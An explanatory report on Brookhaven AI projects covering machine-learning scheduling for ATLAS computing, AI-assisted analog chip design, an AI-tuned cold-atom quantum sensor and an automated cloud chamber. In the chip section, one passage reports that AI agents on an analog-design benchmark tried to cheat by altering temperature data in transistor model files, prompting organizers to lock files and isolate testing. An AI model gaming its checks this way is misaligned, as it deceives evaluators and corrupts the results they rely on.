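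Whether 57.4% is good enough depends on how much harm the mistakes do. A job given too little memory may crash, while one given too much ties up memory that other jobs could use. On the held-back records, only 35% of the tasks that the network put in the fourth memory category belonged there. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the speed of their forecasts with the speed of the scouts, but did not measure whether fewer jobs failed or whole tasks finished sooner. They also left failed tasks out of the training data, so the networks cannot forecast failures.

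### Testing schedulers away from the live system

A bad scheduler could disrupt a million jobs a day, so the same group has built ways to test schedulers safely. In *CGSim*, Vatsavai, Kilic and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator of the ATLAS network that lets researchers plug in their own scheduling rules. They adjusted it to match PanDA's records from January to June 2024, mainly by correcting the processor speed at each site. This cut the typical error in simulated run times from 76% to 17% across 50 sites. They report no comparable figure for queue times, which matter at least as much for scheduling.

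An AI scheduler also needs many examples to learn from, but real job records could expose information about users. So Park, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *AI Surrogate Model for Distributed Computing Workloads*, tested four ways of generating artificial records. They trained on 1.3 million real jobs, drawn from more than two million collected over 150 days. A typical record includes the time, the site, the type and size of the input data, the computing work and the outcome. One record is for a job at Brookhaven in March 2024 that read eight files totaling 52 gigabytes and finished successfully.

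Of the four methods, SMOTE and TabDDPM worked well. SMOTE is an older technique that blends each record with similar ones. TabDDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records. SMOTE reproduced the correlations in the real data more closely, with an average error of 0.011, against 0.036 for TabDDPM and about 0.65 for each of the other two. But SMOTE's records were close to copies of real ones, so Park and colleagues preferred TabDDPM. Kilic and colleagues, largely the same team, returned to SMOTE the following year.

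To make the artificial records, Park and colleagues treated each job separately and assumed that the network was working normally. They do not know whether the method extends to abnormal conditions. A scheduler trained on these records might do worst during a breakdown, when good decisions matter most.

The group has also tried to choose sites for jobs and data together, with the aim of finishing the last job as early as possible. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) used conventional mathematical optimization, without machine learning, in *Alternative Mixed Integer Linear Programming Optimization for Joint Job Scheduling*. They calculated transfer time as file size divided by network speed, and run time as proportional to input size divided by processor speed. Their program finds the best site for each job while holding the job order and data locations fixed. It then fixes the sites, improves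 the order and data locations, and repeats the cycle.

On the largest of three simulated networks, this method finished 7.6% sooner than the best of nine alternatives and 66% sooner than random assignment. The gain over the best alternative was 5.9% on the medium network and 1.7% on the smallest. The nine alternatives did not include PanDA's actual rules.

One of the alternatives, DIANA, sends data-heavy jobs to wherever they can download their files fastest. It came second on the smallest network, but on the largest it took five times as long as random assignment. Even the largest network had only 100 jobs, and the optimizer had 300 seconds to place them. PanDA handles about 3,500 jobs in that time, so a good result at this scale may not carry over to ATLAS.

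### Faults and operators' questions

Kilic and colleagues found that jobs waste a great deal of processor time when they run for hours before crashing or failing to open a remote file. Software that recognized such failures early could stop a job or steer other jobs away from a faulty site. The researchers proposed looking for links between failures and particular sites, datasets or users, but had not yet done so.

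When a computing job fails, Brookhaven's Ask PanDA assistant can already fetch the job's records and log files and pass them to a language model, which suggests a cause and a remedy. *MCP in PanDA* (Nilsson, 2025) reports that the assistant can now also analyze failures caused by users' own programs. In October 2025 it was still running in a local test environment. Nilsson and colleagues had tried it on ATLAS jobs but did not report how often its explanations were right. *chATLAS* (2026) describes a separate assistant that answers ATLAS members' questions in a CERN chat channel, using the experiment's documents.

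Language models could also schedule jobs themselves, but the evidence is limited. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers one such scheduler for supercomputers. The scheduler's developers compared it only in simulation with simple rules, such as running the shortest job first, and with a conventional optimizer.

### What makes data "AI-ready"

Brookhaven's announcement does not define the "AI-ready data" in the project's title. In practice, a program should be able to find, read and interpret the data without help from a specialist. For collider data, that requires:

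- a consistent format that standard software can read
- metadata that explain each quantity, its units and the state of the detector
- provenance, meaning a record of the raw data, software version and calibration behind each file
- access, including a permanent identifier, a valid location and permission to use the data

ATLAS's collision data already meet part of this standard, since Rucio gives every file a unique, permanent name and tracks its copies. The computing system's own records are much less usable. An AI scheduler would need to learn when moving data is worthwhile, but Rucio's transfer records do not include the number of the job that needed the file.

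Hsu and colleagues tried to reconnect the two sets of records from eight days in April 2025 by matching file names, sizes and sites. The data covered 966,453 user jobs and about 1.6 million transfers with a valid task number, but only 1.9% of those transfers could be linked to a job. More than half the transfers belonged to central production and could not have matched a user's job, and excluding them raises the share to about 4%. Looser matching found more links and exposed some waste. In one case, CERN had transferred the same three files twice for one job, but the records listed the second destination as "unknown".

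Much of the remedy is simply to keep better records. If Rucio stored a job number with each transfer, researchers would no longer have to guess which transfers go with which jobs. Hsu and colleagues also expect better records to help more than elaborate methods of working around incomplete or incorrect ones.

Another Genesis Mission effort, TREASURE, will convert collision data from current and retired colliders to a standard form so that researchers can use AI to analyze several experiments together, according to Fermilab. Klimentov's project could add operating records, which are not part of TREASURE's description.

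### Showing that AI beats the existing rules

None of these tests put a trained scheduler in charge of live ATLAS jobs. A convincing trial would compare one with PanDA's current rules under similar conditions. The team could switch a group of sites between the two schedulers every few days and compare many such periods. Randomly assigning individual jobs to the two schedulers would not be enough, because all the jobs share the same queues. If the AI sent its jobs to the quietest sites, the other jobs would wait longer, and the AI would look better than it was.

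Vatsavai and colleagues consider testing new rules across the whole live network impractical, though they accept that single sites could run limited trials. A safer first step would be to let the AI recommend sites without acting on its choices, and to compare its forecasts with what happened.

The most useful measure is the time from submitting a task to receiving all its results, since a few slow jobs can delay a whole analysis. The team would also need to track failures, wasted processor time and network traffic, because a scheduler can improve one of these while making another worse.

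Some of the possible gains look small. In the jobs that Hsu and colleagues matched, transfers took an average of only 8.4% of the waiting time, but those jobs were fewer than 1% of the total and may not be typical. Park and colleagues saw little room for improvement in central production, which is already predictable, and studied only users' jobs. Hsu's sample contains about 120,000 user jobs a day, perhaps an eighth of all ATLAS jobs. The seven-hour wait for scout jobs is a more promising target. A limited live trial of REDWOOD's forecasts could probably measure the time saved within nine months.

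## AI design of custom chips for scientific instruments

Chips near a detector's sensor amplify its signals and digitize them before they reach a computing center. Soumyajit Mandal, of Brookhaven's Instrumentation Division, leads a project that uses AI to speed up the design of custom chips for particle detectors, quantum sensors and fusion diagnostics, which measure the plasma in a fusion machine. (The Department of Energy's list spells Mandal's first name "Soumayajit".) The project probably belongs to a focus area in which the department also wants AI to trace how defects develop in a chip's materials.

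### Why instruments need their own chips

The Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE) illustrates most of the reasons scientific instruments need custom chips. Its detectors are tanks of liquid argon containing wires that pick up tiny charges left by passing particles. A tank of about 33,000 tons could need up to a million wires, according to *Integrated Circuit Design in US High-Energy Physics* (2013). Bringing them all out of the tank would be a major engineering problem, and long wires would add enough noise to hide the signals. So DUNE's designers put the electronics in the argon, at about −186°C.

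*Charge readout electronics for the DUNE horizontal drift far detector* (2026) describes the three types of custom chip that work there, known as ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) because each is made for one job. LArASIC, which Brookhaven designed, amplifies the charge. A second chip digitizes it, and a third sends the data out. The electronics will stay submerged for more than 20 years, according to *The science and technology of liquid argon detectors* (2024). The cold helps them last because it nearly stops most of the processes that wear chips out.

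No chip company would develop a product for so few customers. MicroBooNE, an earlier argon experiment, had 8,256 channels and needed only 516 chips with 16 channels each. Brookhaven's group had about 2,000 such chips made for several experiments by 2015, according to *Summary of the Second Workshop on Liquid Argon Time Projection Chamber Research* (2015). Commercial programmable chips were a risky alternative because nobody had established how long they would last at 77 kelvin (−196°C).

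Power can be an even tighter limit. *Automated and Holistic Co-design of Neural Networks and ASICs* (Kharel, Mukim and colleagues, 2024) cites a particle tracker whose pixels are 15 micrometers wide and must each use less than 100 billionths of a watt. Quantum sensors that work near absolute zero can tolerate little heat from nearby electronics. Chips close to particle collisions or a fusion plasma must also withstand radiation, which gradually changes how their transistors behave. Stony Brook University leads a separate project on "self-healing" readout electronics for such conditions.

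### From specification to silicon

The design of an analog chip starts with a specification, such as limits on an amplifier's noise and power use. An engineer chooses the circuit's components and how they connect, then sets the width and length of each transistor. A simulator calculates how the circuit will behave. The engineer keeps adjusting the sizes, or changes the circuit, until it meets the specification across the expected temperatures and supply voltages.

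Next, the engineer draws the layout, which is the set of shapes that the factory will print in each layer of the chip. Software checks that the layout follows the factory's rules and matches the circuit. The engineer then simulates the circuit again, because the wiring adds small resistances and capacitances. The factory usually takes several months to make the chip, and the laboratory tests it afterward.

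Electronic design automation (EDA) software does much of this work for digital chips. Engineers describe the chip's behavior in code, and the software selects logic gates from a library, places them and wires them together. Small voltage errors don't change a gate's output, because each voltage only has to register as 0 or 1. In an analog circuit, though, the exact voltage often carries the information. Yu, Torbunov and colleagues point out in *AutoSizer* (2026) that a slight change in one transistor can affect several aspects of performance at once, often nonlinearly.

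AI also has few analog circuits to learn from. The open dataset behind *AnalogGenie* (2025), a model that generates new circuits, contains 3,350 designs. To train a similar model, *AnalogToBi* (2026) expands 2,165 circuits into 397,515 sequences, an average of about 184 per circuit.

### From materials to circuits

Circuit simulators use a simplified model of each transistor instead of calculating how electrons move through silicon. The factory fits this model to measurements, usually taken over the temperatures at which ordinary electronics work. The model may be wrong at 4 kelvin or after years of radiation.

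The "materials to circuits" in Mandal's title suggests a longer chain of models. A model of the material would predict, for example, how many defects radiation creates in a transistor's insulating layer. A device model would use that to calculate the current the transistor carries at each voltage, and the circuit simulator would use the result to predict an amplifier's noise. Requirements would pass in the other direction. If the amplifier were too noisy, the simulation would show how much quieter its input transistor had to be, and the device designer would look for a shape or material that met that requirement. A laboratory that buys chips from a commercial factory can't change the silicon, so in practice it would mostly change the transistor's shape or choose another manufacturing process.

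### Saving simulations

Each of these steps can be slow to calculate. One remedy is to train a model, called a surrogate, to imitate the simulator, much as the neural network in the Booster's digital twin imitates a physics program.

Suppose an amplifier may have at most 8 electrons of noise and should use as little power as possible. The engineer can vary the widths of four transistors, each with nine possible values, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 designs. More current through the input transistor reduces its noise but does not reduce noise from the sensor's leakage current. In this invented example, the lowest noise achievable with *P* microwatts is √(36 + 6,400/*P*) electrons.

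| Power (microwatts) | Lowest noise (electrons) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 8.2 |
| 229 | 8.0 |
| 400 | 7.2 |
| 800 | 6.6 |

The best design uses about 229 microwatts. Raising the power from 400 to 800 microwatts would reduce noise by only 0.6 electrons.

Simulating all 6,561 designs at one minute each would take four and a half days. With a surrogate, the engineer simulates 300 designs, trains the surrogate on the results, uses it to rank all 6,561 in seconds, and simulates the 20 most promising. This requires 320 simulations, 95% fewer, which take 5 hours and 20 minutes.

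The final 20 are worth running because they can save power. If the surrogate's predictions could be off by 0.3 electrons, an engineer who relied on them alone would have to aim for 7.7 electrons to be safe. That would take 275 microwatts, a fifth more power than necessary.

Real chips involve the same tradeoff between noise and power. *Front-End ASIC for the STROBE-X HEMA and WFM Detectors* (De Geronimo, 2024) describes an X-ray chip that has about 2.8 electrons of noise with no sensor attached and uses an average of about 670 microwatts per channel. *Development of an FPGA-Based Readout System* (2026) reports that a high-resolution mode adds about 200 microwatts per channel on the NSX1, evidently a chip from the same family.

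### Brookhaven's earlier work

AutoSizer is probably the best guide to the new project. Mandal developed it with three colleagues in Brookhaven's AI department, including Ren, who also leads research there on AI agents for circuit design. The software chooses transistor sizes for a finished circuit. A language model analyzes the circuit, estimates which sizes matter most and selects a few values of each to try. For one amplifier, the model fixed one of four widths and limited the other three, cutting 6,561 combinations to 80. Conventional optimization software then searches the smaller set with a circuit simulator. If the best designs cluster at the edge of a range, the language model can widen it for another search.

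Yu and colleagues tested AutoSizer and six other methods on 24 circuits, with a limit of 300 simulations per trial. These are some of the results for the hardest circuits:

| Method | Trials that met the specification | Simulations to reach the best design | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSizer | 100% | 64 | 25 minutes |
| LEDRO (language model with a fixed optimizer) | 80% | 141 | 23 minutes |
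| Bayesian optimization | 50% | 151 | 31 minutes |
| Genetic algorithm | 50% | 166 | 28 minutes |

AutoSizer needed less than half as many simulations as LEDRO to reach its best design, but its trials took slightly longer. Its clearer advantage is reliability. The team created the benchmark and rebuilt the competing language-model methods itself, so an outside comparison would be useful.

The team also tested AutoSizer on five circuits with parts of the software removed. Without the language model's analysis of the circuit, the success rate fell from 100% to 73%. It rose to 87% when the team also stopped the software from narrowing the initial search, so narrowing the search without the analysis was worse than not narrowing it.

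Kharel and colleagues, including Mandal and Ren, wanted to design a digital neural network small enough to fit inside a detector pixel and measure each pulse there. The network and its circuitry could be configured in 2.2 billion ways. Bayesian optimization proposed designs, and electronic design automation software turned each one into logic gates and estimated its area, power and speed. The team then repeated part of the search using a theoretical formula for energy use in place of the software's estimates. The formula tracked those estimates closely, but the search it guided found fewer usable designs, and they used more area and power. A surrogate model that closely matches the software's estimates could also lead a search to worse designs.

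The main search produced 54 designs that met the team's limits for a pixel, but the limits were generous. The designs could use up to 5 watts per square centimeter, ten times what a typical X-ray pixel uses, going by the paper's figures. They also had to be only as accurate as a model that always predicts the average.

Neither study produced a chip. Both used SKY130, an open-source manufacturing process that comes with ready-made transistor models, so the materials part of Mandal's project appears to be new to the team.

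### General-purpose agents

AutoSizer used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) reports that newer AI agents can do more of the job without specialized software. Seventeen chip designers contributed its 50 tasks, in which the agent starts from a specification and has to choose the circuit as well as the sizes. Fifteen combinations of model and settings each made three two-hour attempts at every task, with success rates from 8% to 78%. Claude Fable 5 came first and cost about $32 an attempt. Extending attempts to six hours raised success rates by 14 to 20 percentage points for the five combinations tested this way.

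The agents were less consistent than these rates suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once, but only 18 on all three attempts. Nearly all the failures were legal circuits that did not meet the specification, so an engineer could not spot them without testing the circuits.

The six-hour success rate of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker model, rose from 59% to 78% when it started each task with a suitable circuit diagram that left out component sizes. Brookhaven's existing detector chips could therefore be a valuable library of starting circuits. Mandal's team will need to show that its framework does better than an off-the-shelf agent with a simulator, which is a harder test than beating Bayesian optimization.

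### Errors in simulation and in silicon

A surrogate is reliable only near the designs it was trained on. If the 300 training designs in the amplifier example all used less than 400 microwatts, a prediction for 2,000 microwatts would be little more than a guess. Optimization makes this worse because it favors designs with unusually good predictions, including some whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

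Simulators can also fail when a design falls outside the transistor model's valid range. In one benchmark run, an agent widened two output transistors from 1 to 4 micrometers and specified 10,000 copies of each, and the simulator gave no result. A plausible but wrong result would have been more dangerous. While preparing the benchmark, reviewers also caught attempts to cheat by altering the temperature data in the transistor models, so the organizers locked those files and tested each circuit in a separate system.

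Some faults appear only in the finished chip. In LArASIC, stress from the package at low temperature gave the channels uneven baseline voltages, according to *Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), Far Detector Technical Design Report, Volume IV* (2020). Engineers revised the chip and received the new version in September 2018. An ordinary circuit simulation would not have shown the problem because it does not include the package, but a model that connected mechanical stress to transistor behavior might have predicted it.

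Each fault of this kind can require another fabrication run. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries will give Genesis Mission researchers access to prototype fabrication on shared wafers, which spread the cost among several designs, Manufacturing Dive reports. Nine months is very little time to design, make and test a chip, so Mandal's first results will probably come from simulation. The team could still check its models by comparing their noise predictions with measurements from chips that Brookhaven already has.

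### Fermilab's larger chip project

Fermilab leads a larger project with similar aims, Accelerating eXtreme Environment Specs-to-Silicon (AXESS), which won Phase II funding in October 2026. According to the Department of Energy, AXESS will design chips for space, high radiation and extreme cold. Its partners include four other national laboratories and Siemens, which makes electronic design automation software, but Fermilab (2026) does not name Brookhaven as a partner. The team wants to go from specification to fabrication in weeks instead of months. Language models coordinate the work and make high-level decisions, while surrogate models assess millions of options within minutes.

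The AXESS team has reported a speedup of about 500 times in designing an algorithm that reads out quantum bits and putting it on a reprogrammable chip. That work requires no transistor sizing, layout or fabrication, so the speedup is weak evidence of how quickly the team could design a custom analog chip. The team's more accurate transistor models for 4 kelvin are closer to Mandal's project.

The two projects overlap considerably. Both cover materials through circuits and are aimed at particle physics, quantum devices and fusion. AXESS also covers the chip's overall architecture and the algorithms that run on it. It can draw on proven Fermilab designs, which *Emerging technologies* describes, for reading out quantum bits and digitizing signals at low temperatures. Mandal's work on sizing analog circuits could complement AXESS. The two laboratories have divided chip design similarly before.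 In 2015, Brookhaven was developing the amplifier and digitizer for liquid-argon detectors while Fermilab designed a digital chip to work with them.

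## An AI-controlled quantum sensor built on cold atoms

Gabriella Carini leads a project to build a quantum sensor that AI can run. The sensor would use very cold atoms coupled to light between two mirrors to make measurements. Brookhaven describes the goal as a platform that automatically tunes and stabilizes sensors for high energy physics experiments. The public descriptions do not specify whether the sensor will measure acceleration, magnetic fields or time.

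### How atoms measure things

Justin Brown and Thad Walker (2025) point out in *Practical Atom-Based Quantum Sensors* that atoms suit sensing partly because they are identical. Any two rubidium-87 atoms behave exactly alike, unlike manufactured springs, which always differ slightly.

To measure acceleration, physicists use lasers to slow a cloud of atoms almost to a standstill, then let it fall through a vacuum. A laser pulse puts each atom into a combination of two states, one of which recoils from the light and follows a slightly different path. After a time *T*, a second pulse swaps the states and turns the paths back toward each other. A third pulse recombines them after another interval *T*. The chance of finding an atom in one state or the other then depends on the phase difference between the paths:

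*φ* = *k* · *g* · *T*²

Here *g* is the acceleration and *k* describes how strongly the light kicks the atoms. For the usual pair of opposing laser beams, *k* is 4π divided by the wavelength.

An atomic clock uses pulses to compare the atoms' natural frequency with that of a laser or microwave source. In a magnetometer, the magnetic field changes how fast the atoms' spins rotate. Many magnetometers work with warm vapor, but an acceleration sensor of this kind needs cold atoms because warm ones fly apart before the last pulse. Rubidium atoms at 500 microkelvin (500 millionths of a degree above absolute zero) drift sideways at about 22 cm a second, compared with about 1 cm a second at 1 microkelvin.

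### What the mirrors add

Measuring an atom forces it into one of two states, much like a coin toss. If the odds are even, a million atoms will split into two groups of 500,000, give or take about 500. A phase change of 0.001 radians would also move 500 atoms between the groups, so a single measurement can't reliably detect a smaller change. In general, *N* independent atoms give a phase uncertainty of 1/√*N* radians, known as the standard quantum limit. Most precision experiments still use uncorrelated atoms and cannot do better, according to the Holland Group's *Sensing with a Quantum Advantage*. Quantum mechanics allows an uncertainty as low as about 1/*N* if the atoms are entangled, meaning their outcomes are linked.

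An optical cavity, a pair of facing mirrors, can create those links. Light bounces between the mirrors and passes the atoms many times, so each atom's faint effect on the light builds up. The atoms shift the cavity's resonant frequency by an amount that depends on how many are in a given state, so physicists can count the atoms in that state without learning which ones they are. If the first count is 300 too high, they can allow for that excess in the final result. The light can also make the atoms influence one another, so that their random outcomes partly cancel.

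*Photon-mediated interactions for quantum sensing and simulation* reports results from both methods, with a phase resolution up to 18 decibels beyond the standard quantum limit. At 18 decibels, the noise variance is about 63 times lower than at the limit, and the uncertainty is about eight times smaller.

The gain can be much smaller in a working sensor. Julián Martínez-Rincón, now at Brookhaven, took part in an experiment with two groups of about 100,000 rubidium atoms, held 20 micrometers apart between mirrors. Entangling the groups made time comparisons 3.5 times more precise but acceleration comparisons only 1.2 times, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *The Entanglement Advantage*.

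### An example with a million atoms

If a million rubidium atoms fall while 780-nanometer laser pulses strike them 0.1 seconds apart, gravity produces a phase of about 1.6 million radians. The atoms' quantum noise limits how precisely one drop can measure that phase.

| A million atoms | Phase uncertainty (radians) | Uncertainty in *g* from one drop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
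| Noise variance cut a hundredfold | 0.0001 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| At the 1/*N* limit | 0.000001 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹² |

Cutting the variance a hundredfold makes the measurement ten times more precise. Getting the same precision from independent atoms would require using 100 million of them or averaging 100 drops.

The improvement could also make the sensor smaller. Because the phase grows with the square of *T*, the correlated atoms could match the original precision with pulses 0.032 seconds apart, and would fall about 2 cm during the measurement instead of 20 cm. This may be one reason the project's title combines "deployable" with "cavity coupled".

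None of this helps if other noise is larger. An unwanted acceleration of one ten-millionth of *g* would change the phase by 0.16 radians, 160 times the quantum noise of the independent atoms. Comparing two interferometers that feel the same disturbance can cancel most of it. *New Quantum Sensor Paves The Way For Future Discoveries In Physics* (Photonics Online, 2026) reports that scientists at Imperial College London have built a prototype that makes such a comparison.

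### Why the sensors rarely leave the laboratory

The operator of a cavity sensor has to get several things right at once:

- **Laser frequency:** the cooling light must stay slightly below the frequency that the atoms absorb most strongly.
- **Laser power:** the power affects how strongly the light slows the atoms and how many the trap catches.
- **Magnetic fields:** one field helps to trap the atoms, while stray fields shift their energy levels.
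- **Cavity length:** with good mirrors, the gap may have to stay constant to within 0.04 nanometers, less than the width of an atom. A steel spacer 10 cm long would expand that much if it warmed by 0.00003°C.
- **Timing:** the lasers and magnetic fields must switch in the right order and at the right moments.

These settings affect one another, and heat, vibration and electrical noise disturb them. The lasers alone can fill a rack, as they do at Imperial, according to Laser Focus World's *Milestone reached on path to large-scale quantum sensors*. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) suggests that finding an experimentalist who can watch continuously may be more of a practical bottleneck than keeping the instruments running.

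*NASA demonstrates 'ultra-cool' quantum sensor for first time in space* (2024) reports that scientists used a cold-atom sensor on the International Space Station to measure the station's vibrations. But automatic tuning would solve only part of the problem of using these sensors outside the laboratory. Abo-Shaeer, of the company Vector Atomic, argues in *Deployable Atomic Clocks and Inertial Sensors* that laboratory devices are so large, fragile and expensive that commercial versions need to be redesigned from the ground up.

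In focus area 8-C, the Department of Energy asked for AI that improves quantum sensors in the field as well as in the laboratory. Its description of 8-B does not mention field use, so the word "deployable" makes it somewhat more likely that Carini's project falls under 8-C.

### Feedback loops, optimizers and agents

An ordinary feedback loop holds one quantity at a chosen value. For example, electronics compare a laser's frequency with a reference and correct any error within microseconds or milliseconds. Such loops are the right tool for controlling laser frequency and cavity length, which vibration can disturb almost instantly. They need no AI, but they cannot determine whether the chosen value is a good one.

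A learned optimizer searches for better values, as Bayesian optimization did on Brookhaven's injectors. Every trial requires a fresh cloud of atoms, which can take a second or more to prepare, so a search takes minutes or hours. That is fast enough to start up a sensor or correct for slow temperature changes.

An AI agent built on a language model can plan the whole job, deciding which stage to tune first, choosing an optimizer and judging whether a poor result comes from bad settings or a broken part. Each decision may take seconds or minutes, so an agent is better suited to supervising a sensor over hours and days. If Carini's platform is to stabilize sensors in real time, conventional electronics will almost certainly have to make the fastest corrections.

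*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an experiment with trapped ions that shows how this can work. Given a few high-level instructions, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 built the sequences needed to cool and test the ions. It also set up a system to counter magnetic noise from 60 Hz power lines. Each cycle of that noise lasts 17 milliseconds, which is much too short for a language model to reply, but the noise repeats, so an agent can work out a correction and let the hardware apply it. The agent reached the equipment through a safety filter, a sensible precaution for software that can change laser power.

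### Results with cold atoms

Physicists have used machine learning to tune these experiments for more than a decade. *Fast machine-learning online optimization of ultra-cold-atom experiments* (2015) is an early example, and *Multiparameter optimisation of a magneto-optical trap using deep learning* (2018) extended the approach to neural networks. In *Review and experimental benchmarking of machine learning algorithms for efficient optimization*, Anton, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared nine optimization techniques on a rubidium cloud, first with 10 settings and then with 18, and scored each technique by the number of atoms it produced. In *Optimizing loading of cold cesium atoms into a hollow-core fiber*, Anderson, Venuturumilli and colleagues (2025) used a similar score to guide atoms into a fiber, and tested the software alongside a manual scan.

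The closest published precedent for Carini's project is QCopilot, a team of language-model agents described in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Copilot for Quantum Sensor* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2025). QCopilot tuned a rubidium experiment in two stages. It first adjusted five trap settings to catch as many atoms as possible, and found the best values in about 100 trials, each averaged over three runs. It then adjusted six settings to make the cloud colder without losing too many atoms. Of the 500 trials in this second stage, 477 produced clouds below 10 microkelvin, the temperature range interferometers generally need.

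QCopilot produced 100 million atoms at less than 1 microkelvin within a few hours, without human help. Sha and colleagues say this was about 100 times faster than manual tuning. Bayesian optimization did the searching, while the agents chose the methods, looked up the hardware's limits and ran the stages in order. The comparison with manual tuning therefore does not show how much of the speedup came from the agents and how much from the optimizer. To measure that, the team would need to run the same optimizer from a simple script.

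Finding faults is a better test of what an agent adds. QCopilot looked for them by running 50 new trials and comparing the correlations between settings and the number of trapped atoms with those from earlier trials. Brighter cooling light normally traps more atoms, but when Sha and colleagues secretly fixed the brightness, so that changing the setting had no effect, that correlation fell by a factor of about 100. When they halved the voltage that controls the magnetic field, two correlations fell more than tenfold, so the cause was less obvious. The faults were large and were introduced one at a time. With 50 trials, chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.14 in either direction, which could hide a small fault.

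An agent can also misread a result. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* warns that more reasoning may only lead a model to produce more plausible explanations. Expert knowledge seems to help. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a knowledge base written for its task of measuring quantum devices. Every model they tested designed better measurements and reasoned more soundly with the knowledge base. Developing a new experimental protocol took an expert a few hours, so even a nine-month project could make time for it.

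### What physicists hope to find

One target is ultralight dark matter. Sebastian Will and Raman Kumar put the possible particle mass between 10⁻²² and 10⁻¹² electronvolts in *Cold Atom Quantum Systems for High-Energy and Nuclear Physics Research*. Particles this light would act together like a wave, which might cause tiny, regular changes in magnetic fields or atomic frequencies. The wave would oscillate about 240 times a second for the heaviest particles and about once every 1.3 years for the lightest.

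A search for the slowest waves would need sensors that stay stable for years, so automatic control may matter more there than a quick start-up. But software that keeps correcting slow drift could also remove a dark matter signal that looks like drift. Carini's team would need to record every adjustment and avoid tuning the sensor on the quantity used for the search.

Several sensors are better than one because a real signal should appear across the network, while most local noise should not. *Long-Baseline Quantum Sensor Network as Dark Matter Haloscope* (2023) describes a search with 15 atomic magnetometers in two shielded rooms about 1,700 km apart. Will and Kumar expect that entangling such sensors could further improve sensitivity.

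Physicists also use falling atoms to look for unknown forces and to test whether different kinds of atoms fall at the same rate. The Imperial group hopes to eventually detect gravitational waves. MIT leads a separate Genesis Mission project on quantum sensors for tests of fundamental physics, with Brookhaven as a partner.

### What Brookhaven and its partners bring

Carini is an electronic engineer known for her work on radiation detectors. Since October 2024 she has run a directorate that includes Brookhaven's Instrumentation Department and its Quantum Network Facility, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Gabriella Carini Leading New Technology Group at Brookhaven Lab*.

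The department's quantum work is mainly on networks, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Quantum Systems*. The department has climate-controlled optical tables and experience with high-quality cavities, although it uses the cavities to produce entangled light. Its sensor research grew out of the network research. In *Quantum Network of Magnetometers*, Martínez-Rincón (2022) proposed adapting quantum memories, which use atoms to store the state of light, to measure magnetic fields.

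Carini (2025) reported in *Technology and Science* that by July 2025 the laboratory was developing a seven-by-seven array of atomic magnetometers. The array could detect magnetic field differences of less than a nanotesla, roughly 1/50,000 of the Earth's field. The laboratory had also made a cloud of cold atoms at about 500 microkelvin, 50 times warmer than most interferometers require, and planned to explore arrays of atomic clocks next.

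Much of the cold-atom expertise will probably come from Will, a physicist who leads Columbia's part of the project (Columbia University, 2026). He also has a 20% appointment at Brookhaven, where Kumar works full time. The two have proposed a $1.5 million ytterbium experiment there, mainly to simulate the physics of nuclei but also to sense dark matter. It would run for three years from October 2026, but their budget doesn't include the lasers for trapping atoms and driving a cavity until the final year, which would be too late for the nine-month Genesis project.

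The third known partner, Infleqtion, is a Colorado company whose products include optical clocks and inertial sensors. Infleqtion (2026) says its role is to work with Brookhaven to design and test deployable atomic sensors that use agentic AI. The quickest way to get a working sensor for the AI to control would be to adapt equipment that the company or Will's Columbia laboratory already has.

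## An automated cloud chamber for studying how rain forms

Arthur Sedlacek, an atmospheric scientist at Brookhaven, leads a project to give AI control of a cloud chamber, a metal box in which researchers make small clouds. A scientist would ask for a particular kind of cloud, and the system would create it and keep it steady while instruments take measurements. Michigan Tech (2026), whose physicist Raymond Shaw is a co-principal investigator, describes the goal as an "embodied AI" control system powered by a large language model. Brookhaven mostly uses that term for AI agents that work through robots, but in this project the agent's "body" would be the chamber.

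### Why rain is hard to model

Weather and climate models divide the atmosphere into cells often several kilometers wide, or about 100 km wide in many climate models. A cloud droplet is about a hundredth of a millimeter across. No computer can follow every droplet, so the models use approximate formulas, called parameterizations, for how droplets form, grow and merge. Errors in these formulas affect forecasts of rain. They also affect forecasts of global warming, because clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) identifies clouds as the factor that makes it hard to tell how hot the planet will get.

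Cloud droplets form on aerosol particles, tiny specks of material such as sea salt, dust or soot. Water vapor condenses on these particles once the air is slightly supersaturated, with a relative humidity above 100%. Condensation enlarges a droplet more slowly as it grows, so in clouds without ice, drizzle depends on droplets colliding and merging. *BNL Cloud Chamber* (Sedlacek, 2025) gives diameters of 0.005 to 0.02 mm for cloud droplets and 0.1 to 0.5 mm for drizzle. A 0.1 mm drizzle drop holds as much water as 1,000 cloud droplets 0.01 mm across.

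Researchers still disagree about what starts the collisions. One hypothesis is that a few unusually large aerosol particles produce large droplets, which then collect smaller ones. Brookhaven scientists tested this with observations and models in *Giant Cloud Condensation Nuclei Facilitate Drizzle Formation in Stratocumulus* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues). An earlier Brookhaven theory held that drizzle forms faster when only a few droplets can grow large, because they face less competition for water (innovations report, *When it rains, it pours*, 2004).

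Averaging can also make formulas inaccurate. ARM's *Marine Stratocumulus Clouds Seem to Consist of Neighborhoods of Relatively Uniform Properties* reports that neighboring droplets in low ocean clouds are similar in size. Models commonly assume a broad mix of sizes, which appears only when researchers average over a large volume of cloud. This assumption can cause errors in the drizzle rate. A newer study involving Brookhaven scientists analyzed more than 700,000 samples of these clouds and found that they drizzle easily even when they contain little water, according to EcoPortal's *Un estudio de Brookhaven aporta nuevas claves para mejorar los modelos* (2026). The researchers want modelers to revise settings that artificially suppress this drizzle.

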